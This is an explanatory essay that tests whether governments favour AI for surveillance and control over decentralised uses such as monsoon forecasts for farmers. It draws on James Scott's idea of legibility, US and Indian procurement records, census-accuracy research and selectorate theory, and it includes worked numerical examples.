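# Do governments choose AI for control? How to judge state incentives in AI adoption

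## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data how to recognise, predict or write things. Suppose a finance ministry has money for one AI project. It can pay for face recognition, to help police identify people on camera, or for crop forecasts, to help farmers decide what to plant and when. Either purchase could be sensible, but many people suspect that governments tend to choose face recognition regardless of the projects' merits, because it gives officials power over people and crop forecasts do not.

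Authorities in India have pursued something close to both. In 2019 the National Crime Records Bureau, which keeps national police data, invited companies to bid for a national face-recognition system, according to Biometric Update's *India issues RFP for national biometric facial recognition system*. In the summer of 2025 the agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers an AI forecast of when the monsoon would begin, up to four weeks ahead of the rain, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (2025) describes farmers using the forecast to decide when to plant, whether to buy more seed, and whether to switch crops or wait. The 38 million figure counts farmers who received the forecast and doesn't measure whether they harvested more.

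### Legibility

Buying face recognition lets police learn who is standing in a street, whereas buying a rain forecast informs farmers and gives the ministry almost no information about them. The cameras increase what the political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), called legibility, which is how easily a state can identify, count, locate and compare the people and property it governs. Permanent surnames, land maps and population registers all increased legibility long before computers did.

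Scott describes the premodern state as partly blind. Its officials knew little about their subjects' wealth, land and harvests, or even who those subjects were, so their interventions were clumsy and often self-defeating. Better records let governments tax and conscript more precisely and prevent rebellions, but also fight disease and relieve the poor. Scott considers such tools ordinary statecraft in themselves, as necessary to welfare and freedom as to a despot's plans. He argues that legibility led to the great planning disasters of the twentieth century only when combined with other conditions.

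So we can't tell a government's aims just from its wanting data. We have to look at what each system is for. Even the monsoon forecast needed some legibility, since it went out by text message and somebody had to have the farmers' phone numbers.

### Five kinds of government AI

Control use means using AI to watch, identify or sanction people, or to predict what they will do. For example, the US Department of Homeland Security bought a licence for face-matching software that helps verify travellers' identity at airports. The purchase is described in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Revenue use means using AI to assess or collect taxes. A tax office might rank returns by how likely they are to contain errors, then audit the highest-ranked ones. Administrative use means using AI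 to run offices or deliver public services. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, has software that analyses veterans' benefit claims.

Decentralised use is publicly supported AI whose users, whether citizens, firms or local bodies, decide for themselves what to do with it. The monsoon forecast is an example because the state supplied information and farmers decided how to act on it. Precision Development, a nonprofit that sends advice to farmers, reports in *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* that farmers planted less land after learning that the growing season would be shorter than they expected.

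Military use, such as image recognition for reconnaissance units, needs a separate category. An army may buy a great deal of AI without intending to control its own country's population, and its spending can far exceed all other government spending on AI. The Defense Department accounts for nearly all the potential value of the US contracts analysed in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026). Counting those contracts as spending on control would make control look like the main purpose of the total, whatever the other contracts were for.

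Neither the technique nor the buyer determines what kind of AI a system is. Officials also use face recognition to unlock their phones, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) treats as routine office AI in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Homeland Security buys face-matching software and also software that identifies the areas most in need of attention after a natural disaster.

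Some systems, such as benefit-fraud detection, are hard to classify. The office that runs it is delivering a public service and saving public money, but a claimant it flags may face an investigation or lose a payment. OMB's 2025 memo to federal agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, puts applications for benefits, fraud detection and biometric access to benefit systems in a single category. A workable rule is to classify a system by what officials do to a person with its output. It is a control use if they investigate or penalise, even inside a welfare office, and administrative if they offer help. By that rule, the software that the veterans' department commissioned to find signs of suicidal thoughts in survey answers is administrative, because its purpose is presumably to help staff reach those people. Reasonable people will still disagree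 about fraud detection, so a careful count gives totals both with and without it.

Digital identity is harder to classify. An identity scheme such as Aadhaar, India's national biometric programme, lets people prove who they are and claim what the state owes them, but an agency with access to the same records can also trace them. India's Supreme Court gave a landmark ruling on individual privacy in 2017 in a case about Aadhaar, as DW noted in *India setting up world's biggest facial recognition system*. The 2019 police tender did not mention Aadhaar but proposed to draw on passport photographs and a database from the ministry for women and children. It makes little sense to classify a whole identity scheme as either administration or control, because a check that someone starts to collect a pension is administrative, while a police search of the same database is control.

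### Three claims

"Governments choose AI for control" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Share: most government AI is for control | A full count, sorted by use, in which control makes up more than half | A full count in which control stays below half, even with a generous allowance for secret systems |
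| Bias: governments buy more control than its benefits justify | Control systems that keep winning funds although evaluations find that other projects do more good for the same money | Evaluations in which control systems do at least as much good as the projects that officials passed over |
| Displacement: control crowds out decentralised uses | Decentralised projects that lose money, staff or data when control spending rises for some unrelated reason | Decentralised projects that carry on, or gain, after such a rise |

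The share claim looks the easiest to test, and the published cases count against it. *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, studied 200 government uses of AI across eleven functions. It found AI most common in public services, justice and civic participation, and less common in tax administration. Only a few of the 200 uses gave citizens or businesses an AI system to use themselves. This should worry anyone who cares about decentralised uses, but it does not support the share claim, because most of the other uses are administrative. However, the 200 cases are not a complete count, and they are unlikely to include secret systems.

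A government is biased toward control if it keeps spending on control even though the last rupee spent there would do more good elsewhere. A government that cared only about public benefit would move money between cameras and forecasts until one more rupee did equal good in either. Spending a large share on control therefore doesn't prove bias. A country with a serious terrorism problem might rightly spend most of its AI money on security, while a peaceful one might own a handful of cameras and have wasted the money on every one. Bias is hard to test for because hardly anyone measures how much good the spending does. The OECD found that most governments lack a process for weighing the results of their AI, including harms. Without such figures, anyone judging bias has to rely on indirect signs. Raman Jit Singh Chima of Access Now, a digital-rights group, complained to DW that the Indian police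 system came with "no clarity on what problems they are trying to solve". That is a reason for suspicion, though a badly explained project can still be useful.

Displacement is the hardest to show, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. India's pursuit of both projects does not refute it, because when budgets grow, both kinds of spending can rise even while one holds the other back. Expertise can also run short. Officials at all five departments and agencies that GAO examined complained of limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers, and an engineer can't spend the same hours on face matching and forecasting. But the opposite effect is also plausible, since a data centre or a trained procurement team that a government acquires for its police can later serve its farmers.

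### Rival explanations

If a careful count found that a government's AI systems were weighted toward control, a preference for control would explain it, but so would several more ordinary causes. Each explanation should produce distinct evidence.

The most obvious reason for a government to buy AI surveillance is a real threat. Police in Jammu and Kashmir, a territory with a long insurgency, sought a supplier for 200 face-recognition cameras, continuing a push to use such systems against terrorism, according to Biometric Update's *Police seek provider for live facial recognition surveillance*. If threats drive purchases, purchases should follow attacks and crime, whereas purchases driven by rulers' fear of their own citizens should follow protests, including peaceful ones. Because the police help decide what counts as terrorism, records of attacks from outside the police are more useful for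 this test.

Police may also adopt AI faster than other offices because they already have the data. The Indian tender, for example, named passport, crime and prison records as sources of photographs. Elsewhere in government, the OECD found that officials struggle to obtain and share good data. If this explanation is right, any office with equally rich records should adopt AI at about the same pace, whatever its purpose. But the explanation is weaker than it seems, because states choose what to record and may collect many photographs of faces but few soil samples.

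An official who must defend a budget wants numbers for the annual report, and so has reason to prefer the cameras even without caring about control. Matches and arrests are easy to count within a month. The value of sowing two weeks later appears only at harvest, is spread over millions of fields, and consists partly of avoided losses. That official would have the same reason to favor a system that clears benefit claims quickly, so this explanation predicts plenty of administrative AI as well as AI for control.

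Vendors also influence which AI tools governments adopt. GAO distinguishes agency-directed purchases from vendor-driven ones. For example, the General Services Administration, which handles shared buying for the federal government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot as an extra. No one had set a requirement for the chatbot. If vendors drive adoption, very different governments should end up with the same products at about the same time.

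The law can push agencies towards AI or hold them back. A border agency with a legal duty to check identities needs some way to do it, while perhaps no law requires anyone to forecast rain. The OECD suggests the rules on tax data as one possible reason why tax offices use comparatively little AI. Purchases that cluster just after a new statute are evidence that a legal mandate prompted them. But governments write or propose most statutes, so we often still have to ask why the government wanted the mandate.

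### How governments buy AI, and the words in the records

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from purchase records. GAO divides a US federal purchase into the periods before, at and after the award of a contract. OMB sets out the steps for buying AI in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Officials first define what they need, with a team that may include engineers, lawyers and privacy staff, and make an initial estimate of how much the system could affect people's rights or safety. They then research the market and watch demonstrations. Next they publish a solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid, and test what the bidders offer. The contract should cover who owns the data, how the agency will monitor the system and how it could change suppliers. An official must authorise the system before it goes live, and when the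 contract ends the agency arranges to keep access to its data.

Many purchases skip part of this process. An agency can order from a catalogue of approved vendors or add AI to a contract it already has. Staff at the federal disaster agency told GAO that using an existing contract let them meet their deadlines but left them unable to require the vendor to test the system after the award. When interpreting the records, the stage of the purchase matters as much as the purchasing route. Both Indian police documents are invitations to bid, so they are good evidence of what the police wanted, but they don't show that a camera ever recognised anyone.

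A use-case inventory is a published list of the AI systems that a government's agencies report using or developing. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 entries in the American inventory for 2025. An entry can be a system in full operation, a pilot, a project still in development or one that the agency has recently dropped. The news site FedScoop reported that most are pilots or at an earlier stage. The number of entries also doesn't measure scale, since a tool for ten clerks and a system that scans every airport passenger each count once.

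The reporting rules also skew any share calculated from the inventory, in opposite directions. Agencies may report twenty common office uses, such as drafting documents or summarising meetings, once each regardless of how many offices have them, which shrinks the administrative total. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. Other agencies may withhold entries that disclosure law protects, including some law-enforcement material, but not merely to avoid embarrassment.

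Obligated funds are a better guide than potential value to what a government has chosen so far. Obligated funds are what the government has committed under a contract. Potential value is the most the contract could come to be worth, so it includes purchases the government may never make. OMB and Treasury's *Amount of Award, Federal Action Obligation, Non-Federal Funding Amount* (2015) defines it as the total if the agency takes up every option. For example, if an agency signs a one-year contract for $2 million with four optional years at the same annual price, it commits $2 million, but the potential value is $10 million. If the agency never renews, it never commits the other $8 million. Denford and colleagues found $7.2 billion obligated on federal AI contracts against $91.8 billion in potential value. In an earlier study in the same series, Brookings researchers found large new contracts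 with no money committed, and guessed that officials had simply set their potential value at the highest amount they could sign for.

The last term, high-impact use, is the US label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. It covers more than control, because OMB presumes that medical diagnosis and the safety systems in dams and power plants are high-impact, as well as police biometrics and crime forecasting. Until 2025 agencies used two labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", as the Federation of American Scientists has described, which made it easier to separate systems such as those in dams from uses that affect rights. The single label also depends on each agency's judgement. Officials can decide in writing that a system on the presumed list does not qualify, and FedScoop found that agencies differ widely in how many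 high-impact uses they disclose.

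## What states see and lose when they simplify society

OMB's single high-impact label is a kind of simplification officials make all the time, usually with little consequence. In *Seeing Like a State*, James Scott argues that whether such a simplification leads to disaster depends less on the records than on how officials use them and whether anyone can stop those officials.

### Trees, land and names

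Scott's first example is forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where foresters wanted to know how much timber, and so how much revenue, a forest could yield each year. Their accounts left out everything else that peasants took from the same woods, including fodder, fruit, kindling, resin and bark for tanning. The foresters defined a standard tree, worked out how much wood it held at each size, and counted the trees of each size. In one method, assistants walked abreast through a plot with a known number of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and hammered a nail of the right colour into every trunk. They then subtracted the nails left over from the number they had started with to get the count.

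The foresters had so far simplified only their records. They then simplified the forest to match, clearing the old mixed woods and planting rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, all of the same age and with no undergrowth. The new forests were easy to count and to fell, and the first crop was excellent. Spruce takes about eighty years to mature, so foresters elsewhere had copied the method long before anyone saw that the second crop often did badly. The first trees had lived off soil that the mixed forest had built up, and the clearing had removed much of the life that renewed the soil and kept pests down. Scott cites an estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce cut production by 20 to 30 percent. Foresters eventually put out nesting boxes and raised ant colonies to replace what their predecessors had cleared away. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), an essay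 on Scott's book, notes that he also records the ecological destruction that followed when Germans exported these principles to Southeast Asia.

Land registers began with a similar problem, because distant tax offices could not use village arrangements for sharing land. In many villages, one family could grow grain in a field, the neighbours could graze animals on the stubble after harvest, and someone else could own the fruit of the trees along its edge. Villagers understood these arrangements, but the tax office wanted a map of plots, each with an area and one owner who owed the tax. Once the register had legal force, the person it named had a strong claim to the whole field, and the neighbours could lose their grazing. People who understood the new paperwork gained at the expense of those who didn't.

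People also change their behaviour to suit a measure. French officials once taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, which roughly tracked a house's size and which an assessor could count from the street. Peasants then built houses with fewer openings, and Scott reports that the dark, airless rooms harmed their health for more than a century. Better records also don't always increase tax revenue. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), a study of the land register that France began under Napoleon, argues that when politics is unstable, the effects of such a register may be limited to the local level.

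Permanent surnames let officials follow a person from a tax roll to a conscription list. In 1849 Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, decided that the names Filipinos used were too confusing to administer, and ordered every family to take a surname from an official list. Many towns received only a few pages of this alphabetical list, so whole towns ended up with surnames that began with the same letter. Neighbours could often tell from the older names whose child someone was, and many people kept using them, though Clavería told teachers to forbid it. The decree was high-handed and unevenly enforced, but no famine followed, and a fixed surname can also help someone prove an inheritance or claim a pension.

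### Tanzania's villages

Villagisation in Tanzania did far more damage. Most rural Tanzanians lived in scattered homesteads, and some moved with their herds. President Julius Nyerere wanted them in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water, and where officials could also supervise farming. He first hoped people would move voluntarily, but few did, and in 1973 he made moving compulsory. By 1976 officials had moved at least five million people, by Scott's count, sometimes burning the old houses so that nobody could return.

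Planners in Tanzania laid out houses in rows along roads and drew up large block farms, often with one crop and a fixed timetable. They treated farmers as interchangeable, though much of what a farmer knew was specific to one place, such as which soil held water in a dry year, which crops did well side by side, and when to move the cattle. That knowledge lost much of its value when the farmer moved thirty miles. Scott reports that roughly 60 percent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuited to permanent farming, so people had to walk long distances to usable fields. The country imported huge amounts of food between 1973 and 1975.

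How much of this the villages caused is harder to say. An account from the United Nations University describes a collapse in farm output per head in the second decade of independence, which fits Scott's story. But it also finds that export crops did worse than food for the domestic market, and that among cereals only sorghum and millet declined. Drought struck in the same years as the moves, and low prices from state buyers gave farmers reason to abandon export crops. The evidence on land is more direct. *Operation Vijiji and its Aftermath* (2022), a history of Mbulu District in the north-west, traces considerable land disputes over four decades to nationalisation and the moves.

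Scott uses the Greek word metis for the practical local knowledge that the planners ignored. One of his examples is the advice that Squanto, a Native American, is supposed to have given settlers in New England to plant corn when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac might give a date instead, which is easier to print but wrong in a late spring or on a cold hillside, whereas the oaks respond to the same weather as the corn. An official could write down Squanto's rule, but it is harder to write down the judgement of someone who has farmed one hillside for thirty years and knows when to break the rule.

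### Why legibility is not enough

If simplification were enough to cause disaster, every country with surnames would have had one. Scott argues that the worst schemes combined four conditions:

- **Administrative ordering**: officials have made nature or society legible, with maps, registers and standard categories.
- **High-modernist ideology**: planners are confident that they can redesign society from the centre by a scientific plan, and see little to learn from the people who live in it.
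- **An authoritarian state**: rulers are willing and able to use force to carry out the plan.
- **A weak civil society**: courts, newspapers, unions, churches or opposition parties are unable to resist, often because of war, revolution or colonial rule.

Legibility, the first of these, makes large schemes possible, but it doesn't give a state a reason to attempt one or remove the people who would object. Scott doesn't blame science. *High modernism and expert knowledge* reads his book as "fundamentally anti-authoritarian" and takes a moderate lesson from it, which is to distrust experiments that would transform everything at once and to let the people a policy affects help design it.

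The conditions are also matters of degree. Tanzania was a one-party state, but a fairly poor and weak one, and many peasants evaded the plan or drifted back. Scott thinks this is partly why villagisation killed far fewer people than Soviet collectivisation, which had a similar design but a much more ruthless state behind it. Likewise, the same face-recognition software can be much more dangerous in one country than another. A buyer's data plan shows whether the first condition holds. To judge the rest, we need to know whether officials would abandon the system after a bad trial, whether people can refuse it, and whether a court or newspaper could force a change.

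### Objections to Scott

One objection is that Scott blames states for something every large organisation does. A price reduces everything that went into a loaf of bread to a single number, and buyers usually welcome that. In an essay on AI and society, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, groups markets, bureaucracies and democracy together because they all depend on simplified summaries of a world too complex to handle in full. Opinion polls simplify too, and they inform citizens as well as rulers. Scott concedes much of this, writing that big companies simplify as drastically as states do, though a company's simplifications have to be profitable.

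Scott's officials wanted to cover a whole territory with one uniform grid, but the anthropologist James Ferguson argues in *Seeing Like an Oil Company* that firms extracting minerals in Africa secure only the few places that produce money and ignore the country in between. Governments can do the same, for example by putting cameras around a ministry and a port while leaving rural births unregistered. Scott's theory would lead us to look for a state that records too much, so we could miss one that records only what its rulers find useful.

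A more damaging objection is that Scott set out to explain disasters and chose only disasters as his cases. We can learn from them what the disasters had in common, but not how often legibility ends badly, just as we can't learn how often planes crash by studying only crashes. To test the four conditions, someone would need to look for schemes that met all four and succeeded, and schemes that met only one or two and still failed. The result would also depend on how success is measured. Villagisation was partly an attempt to make one nation out of a very diverse population, and it could have achieved that even if harvests suffered. *State Building in a Diverse Society* treats it as a state-building experiment and studies its long-run effects on national identity.

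Vaccination campaigns are an obvious example of the neglected successes, because they require knowing where the children are. If Scott's critics are right, states that know more about their people should, on average, do more for them.

### Counting errors in people's ages

A government's own claims about how well it knows its people are poor evidence, so the political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang looked at the accuracy of censuses. They used this approach in *The Art of Counting the Governed* (2013), a working paper on civil war and state presence, and developed it in *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017).

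They looked at the ages people give to census-takers. People who don't know their exact age tend to round it, so a poor census shows too many people aged 30, 35 and 40 and too few aged 31 or 37. In an accurate census, about a tenth of ages should end in each digit, after adjusting for there being more young people than old. The Myers index adds up how far each digit's share is from 10 percent and halves the total. If 19 percent of ages end in 0, 19 percent end in 5, and 7.75 percent end in each of the other eight digits, the gaps add up to 36 and the index is 18. This means that at least 18 percent of people would have to report a different final digit to make the pattern even. A perfect score is 0, and the score would be 90 if everyone gave an age ending in 0.

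The index tracks legibility because a state that registers births, enrols children in school and issues papers gives people a recorded age that census-takers can check. Lee and Zhang theorise that such a state can also deal with free-riders. Most people would like a road but would prefer that others pay for it. If officials know who owes what, they can make shirkers contribute, which gives everyone else more reason to pay. As the theory predicts, Lee and Zhang found that more legible states collected more tax and provided more public goods.

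This is good evidence against the idea that legibility is generally harmful. It is weaker evidence that legibility causes the benefits, because schools are a public good and also teach people to count. A government that built schools for some other reason would get a more accurate census as a by-product. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari, in *Cognition, Culture, and State Capacity*, studied this problem in nineteenth-century Italy, using the census to compare rounding by province, education, sex and marital status. They found that rounding tracks education, but that numeracy alone can't explain the pattern, because culture and state capacity also mattered. So the index measures other things as well as legibility.

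Other researchers don't rely on ages. In *The Lay of the Land*, Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020) recorded whether states had five institutions and policies for gathering information, including a reliable census, regular statistical yearbooks and population registers. Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, in *No taxation without informational foundation*, combined cross-national statistics with the histories of Argentina and Chile, and concluded that being able to gather information helps states build the capacity to tax. The link with taxation is fairly convincing because methods with different weaknesses agree on it. Whether taxpayers then gain more say over how rulers spend the money is a separate question.

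These results give only limited support for buying AI. A first census or birth register records people about whom the state knew almost nothing, while a new face-recognition system mostly adds detail about people whose photographs the police already have. The census or register could therefore bring large gains even if the face-recognition system brings none.

### Does machine learning change the argument?

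The Prussian foresters sorted trees into five sizes because nobody could record every leaf. Drones with cameras can now record nearly that much detail, and software can identify each species, the undergrowth and the dead wood. If officials simplified only because they had too few clerks, cheap computing should have removed much of the problem Scott described.

Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the state*, argue that AI replaces the older, statistical way of knowing a population. They describe a shift from variables to patterns, from rules to associations, and from surveys to sensors. For example, a government that uses statistics to find poor households chooses variables such as income and family size, asks about them in a survey, and applies a rule that anyone below a certain line gets help. With machine learning, it might instead use software to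 find patterns associated with poverty in satellite images and phone records. Officials don't have to decide in advance that roofing material matters, and households don't have to answer a survey. Törnberg and colleagues offer this as a research agenda and leave open how far governments have actually changed.

In *Learning Like a State* (2020), the sociologist Marion Fourcade and the legal scholar Jeff Gordon describe a similar change but are more worried by it. They call the new kind of government "dataist". High-modernist officials had to simplify society to make it legible, while dataist officials collect all the data they can and let the categories emerge from them. They focus less on whole people than on events, such as a hospital visit, a police stop or a commute. But the data come disproportionately from people who can't avoid the state. Fourcade and Gordon point out that schools,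 prisons, border posts and welfare offices produce records about children, prisoners, foreigners and the poor. A wealthy family that uses private doctors and never meets the police may leave far fewer records, so even extremely detailed data can give a lopsided picture of the country.

They also separate two kinds of accountability. A citizen might win the right to a well-calibrated decision, meaning one that makes good use of the available data, and still have no say over which data the state collects. A perfectly calibrated fraud score for welfare claimants would satisfy the first kind, but the government would still not have explained why it scores claimants and not tax evaders.

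Henry Farrell and Fourcade, in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), emphasize continuity more. In their account, algorithms sort people into classes as a bureaucracy does and adjust themselves as a market does, but the adjustment is much harder to see. If a census office leaves an ethnic group off its form, the omission is public, and members of the group can find each other and campaign. A person whom software places in a high-risk cluster may not know that the cluster exists or who else is in it. This affects Scott's fourth condition, because civil society can hardly resist a category that nobody outside the office has seen.

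All three accounts are mainly theory. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay helps with the partly technical question of how much local detail machine learning keeps. Training a model for good average performance means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations. Users may get no sign that the model is handling a case badly. Results tend to be worse for small groups and in new circumstances, where local knowledge is most valuable.

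Even a company with a great deal of data can misread people. *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024) cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey on the categories Facebook assigned to its users for advertising. Of those surveyed, 13 percent thought the categories described them very accurately and 46 percent somewhat accurately, while 27 percent felt misrepresented and 11 percent had no categories. Models have improved greatly since then, and the best current systems would probably do better. Facebook may also never have needed to be more accurate, because an advertiser loses little by showing an ad to the wrong person, whereas a welfare office making errors at that rate would do serious harm.

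But better models don't correct the foresters' original mistake, which was to care only about timber. If the foresters train a drone's software to predict the value of the wood, it will learn to ignore the fodder and medicinal bark, even though both are visible in the pictures. The software takes in far more detail than a man counting trees with a box of nails, but it still reduces that detail to the one number the foresters asked for, so whoever chooses the number decides what counts as a good forest.

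Officials could use the same technology to notice a wider range of problems. A language model can process thousands of free-text complaints that a clerk would once have sorted into six categories, and can be used to identify problems that no form anticipated. Fourcade and Gordon call this "seeing like a citizen", meaning that a government identifies problems from the standpoint of the people who have them. This requires officials to ask citizens about their problems and change plans in response. Machine learning therefore weakens one step of Scott's argument, that a state must discard detail to govern at scale, but doesn't affect the steps about ambition, force and resistance.

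### Questions to ask about a proposed system

*What does it record?* The solicitation usually names the data sources, as the Indian police tender did. It is worth checking who is missing from them as well as who is included. A system trained on prison records, for example, has a lot of data on people the police have already caught but may have little on anyone else.

To find out what an AI system leaves out, we need to know its target, the one thing it predicts or maximises, and then ask the people affected what else they care about. A camera can match a face at a protest without recording whether the person came to march, to cover it as a journalist or to buy lunch. A buyer should also ask for error rates in unusual cases, because a low average can hide high rates in those cases.

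*Who can correct it?* A right of appeal is worth little to someone who doesn't know that a computer was involved, or who loses the payment while the appeal is pending. It also matters who has to prove the error. Australia's Robodebt scheme left welfare recipients to disprove debts that a computer had estimated, and a man whom a camera has mistaken for a suspect has to convince the police. India's monsoon forecast also leaves out details, including the soil in each field and whether the farmer can afford seed, but the farmer knows those things and can ignore the forecast if it looks wrong for her valley.

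## Predicting purchases from who keeps the leader in office

A forecast that farmers are free to ignore may help them, but that alone gives a leader no reason to pay for it. Selectorate theory is meant to predict what leaders will pay for, based on whose support they need. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that all leaders want to stay in office, whatever their other goals, because they can't achieve those goals after losing it.

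### Supporters and rewards

The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine how many votes a leader needs. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members, and the coalition might be a few hundred senior officials and officers.

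Leaders keep their supporters with two kinds of spending. Everyone benefits from public goods, such as the rule of law or national defence. Private rewards, such as a monopoly or a share of the bribes, go only to people the leader chooses. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, divide the leader's budget, R, into three parts, which we can write as

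R = px + Wg + K

Here x is the quantity of public goods, p is their price, g is the private reward to each supporter, and K is what the leader keeps. If the coalition doubles, the leader has to spend twice as much to give each supporter the same private reward, while the same public goods cost no more. So the larger the coalition, the more a leader relies on public goods.

The size of the selectorate affects how easily a leader can replace a supporter. A challenger can promise the leader's supporters anything, but will form a new coalition of favourites after winning. A supporter who defected has only a W/S chance of being in it.

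Suppose a leader has a budget of 1,000, needs 100 supporters and pays them only in private rewards. A challenger can offer the whole budget, or 10 each, in the first year, but will then behave like any other incumbent. If supporters value next year's reward at a fraction d of this year's, a simplified version of the model says the leader can hold them by spending

R × (1 − d) / (1 − d × W/S)

Let d be one half. With a selectorate of 200, a defector has an even chance of staying on the payroll, and the leader has to spend 667 and can keep 333. With a selectorate of 10,000, the chance is 1 percent, so the leader has to spend only 503 and can keep 497. Leaders therefore do best with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, as in a country where everyone can vote in a rigged election. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic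 leaders, on average.

### Who would pay for crop forecasts?

In a country of 100,000 citizens, crop forecasts might cost 200 and be worth 0.05 to each citizen. The total benefit would be 5,000, or 25 times the cost. The leader could instead share the 200 among the W members of the coalition, giving each 200/W. Members gain more from the forecasts only if 0.05 is greater than 200/W, that is, if W is above 4,000.

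With a coalition of 1,000, each supporter would get 0.20 in cash, four times what the forecasts are worth to them, so the leader passes over an excellent project without losing support. With a coalition of 50,000, each supporter would get only 0.004 in cash, much less than the forecasts are worth. The leader of the smaller coalition has another reason to prefer cash, which is that supporters who defect will probably lose it but will still get the forecasts, whoever is in power.

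The figure of 4,000 depends on supporters valuing forecasts as much as everyone else does. A coalition of generals who own no land might get nothing from the forecasts, while a few hundred big landowners might demand them. The example also leaves out any extra tax revenue from better harvests, which could make the forecasts worth buying even for a leader with few supporters.

A leader can also turn a public good into a private reward. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite Robert Bates's account of African governments that bought crops from all farmers at low prices, then gave cheap loans, seed and fertiliser to the farmers they favoured. A government could do the same with forecasts by sending them only to loyal districts, or by giving the contract to a friend's company. So we can't learn much from the word "agriculture" in a budget unless we also know who receives the forecasts and whether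 companies had to compete for the contract.

### Adding surveillance

A leader who chooses bribes over forecasts may still buy surveillance cameras, because they make losing office less likely. Suppose a system costs 200 and cuts the leader's risk of removal from 10 percent to 2 percent. If the leader values staying in office at 3,000, the system is worth 8 percent of that, or 240.

Forecasts are worth 0.05 × W to the leader, because supporters who receive them will accept that much less in cash. The table shows what a leader with only 200 to spend would choose.

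| Coalition | Value of forecasts to the leader | Value of cash | Value of surveillance | Choice without surveillance on offer | Choice with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 240 | Cash | Surveillance |
| 4,500 | 225 | 200 | 240 | Forecasts | Surveillance |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 200 | 240 | Forecasts | Forecasts |

The leader now chooses forecasts only if the coalition exceeds 4,800. A ruler who expects prison or death after losing office might value staying at 10,000, which raises the threshold to 16,000. Most democratic leaders can lose an election without facing either, so the same reduction in risk is worth less to them. The leader has to choose between the two purchases only when money is short. With 400 to spend, the leader of the largest coalition would buy both, since each is worth more than it costs.

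Surveillance can also reduce the number of people whose loyalty the leader has to buy. Suppose the coalition is 5,000, including 2,000 soldiers, police and officials. Sharing out 200 would give each supporter 0.04, so the leader pays for forecasts instead. Then the government buys an AI surveillance system that does the work of those 2,000 people, and the coalition falls to 3,000. The same 200 would now give each supporter 0.067, so the leader cancels the forecasts. Their cost and benefit haven't changed, and the surveillance system took none of their budget. Control can displace decentralised uses in this way, and someone comparing budgets could easily miss it.

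The effect also depends on whom the leader fears. The theory predicts that leaders who mainly fear a popular revolt will enlarge their coalitions, while leaders who mainly fear a coup will shrink them (Smith 2023). If cameras make revolt less likely, they remove a reason to share power and leave a coup as the main danger. Researchers have looked for signs that fear of revolt drives purchases in China.

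A ruler who fears revolt has more reason to restrict some public goods than others. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that some leaders respond to the threat by suppressing goods that help rebels organise, such as freedom of assembly and information, while others try to appease people with more public goods, and that the choice depends partly on where the government gets its money. Rain forecasts are of little use to rebels, so even a frightened ruler has little reason to withhold them. An AI tool that helps strangers publish, translate and plan together is more threatening. We should therefore expect some autocrats to fund narrow AI tools for farmers while restricting general-purpose ones, and we shouldn't treat their funding of farming tools as evidence that general-purpose tools don't worry them.

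### Does coalition size really predict policy?

The researchers who proposed the theory tested it by scoring the size of countries' coalitions on a five-point scale, using an existing dataset on political institutions. They reported that countries with larger coalitions had higher incomes, faster growth, more civil liberties, better health and education, and less corruption. In the 2003 book, they estimated that living under the largest type of coalition rather than the smallest added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy.

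The effect of coalition size is hard to isolate because countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, which also tend to have free newspapers and independent courts. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) showed that the original analysis failed to separate coalition size from the rest of democracy. Suppose large coalitions and free newspapers nearly always occur together, and people live longer where they do. An ordinary regression attributes to coalition size only the differences that newspapers can't account for. The original analysis instead removed from its measure of democracy everything that measure shared with coalition size, and so attributed the entire overlap to coalition size. Clarke and Stone proved that this produces the same bias as leaving democracy out.

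They then reran 70 of the book's results with democracy properly included. Twenty-eight were no longer statistically significant, and 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70, and the estimate for life expectancy was more than four times too large. Larger coalitions had appeared to be associated with higher government spending, but after the correction they were associated with lower spending.

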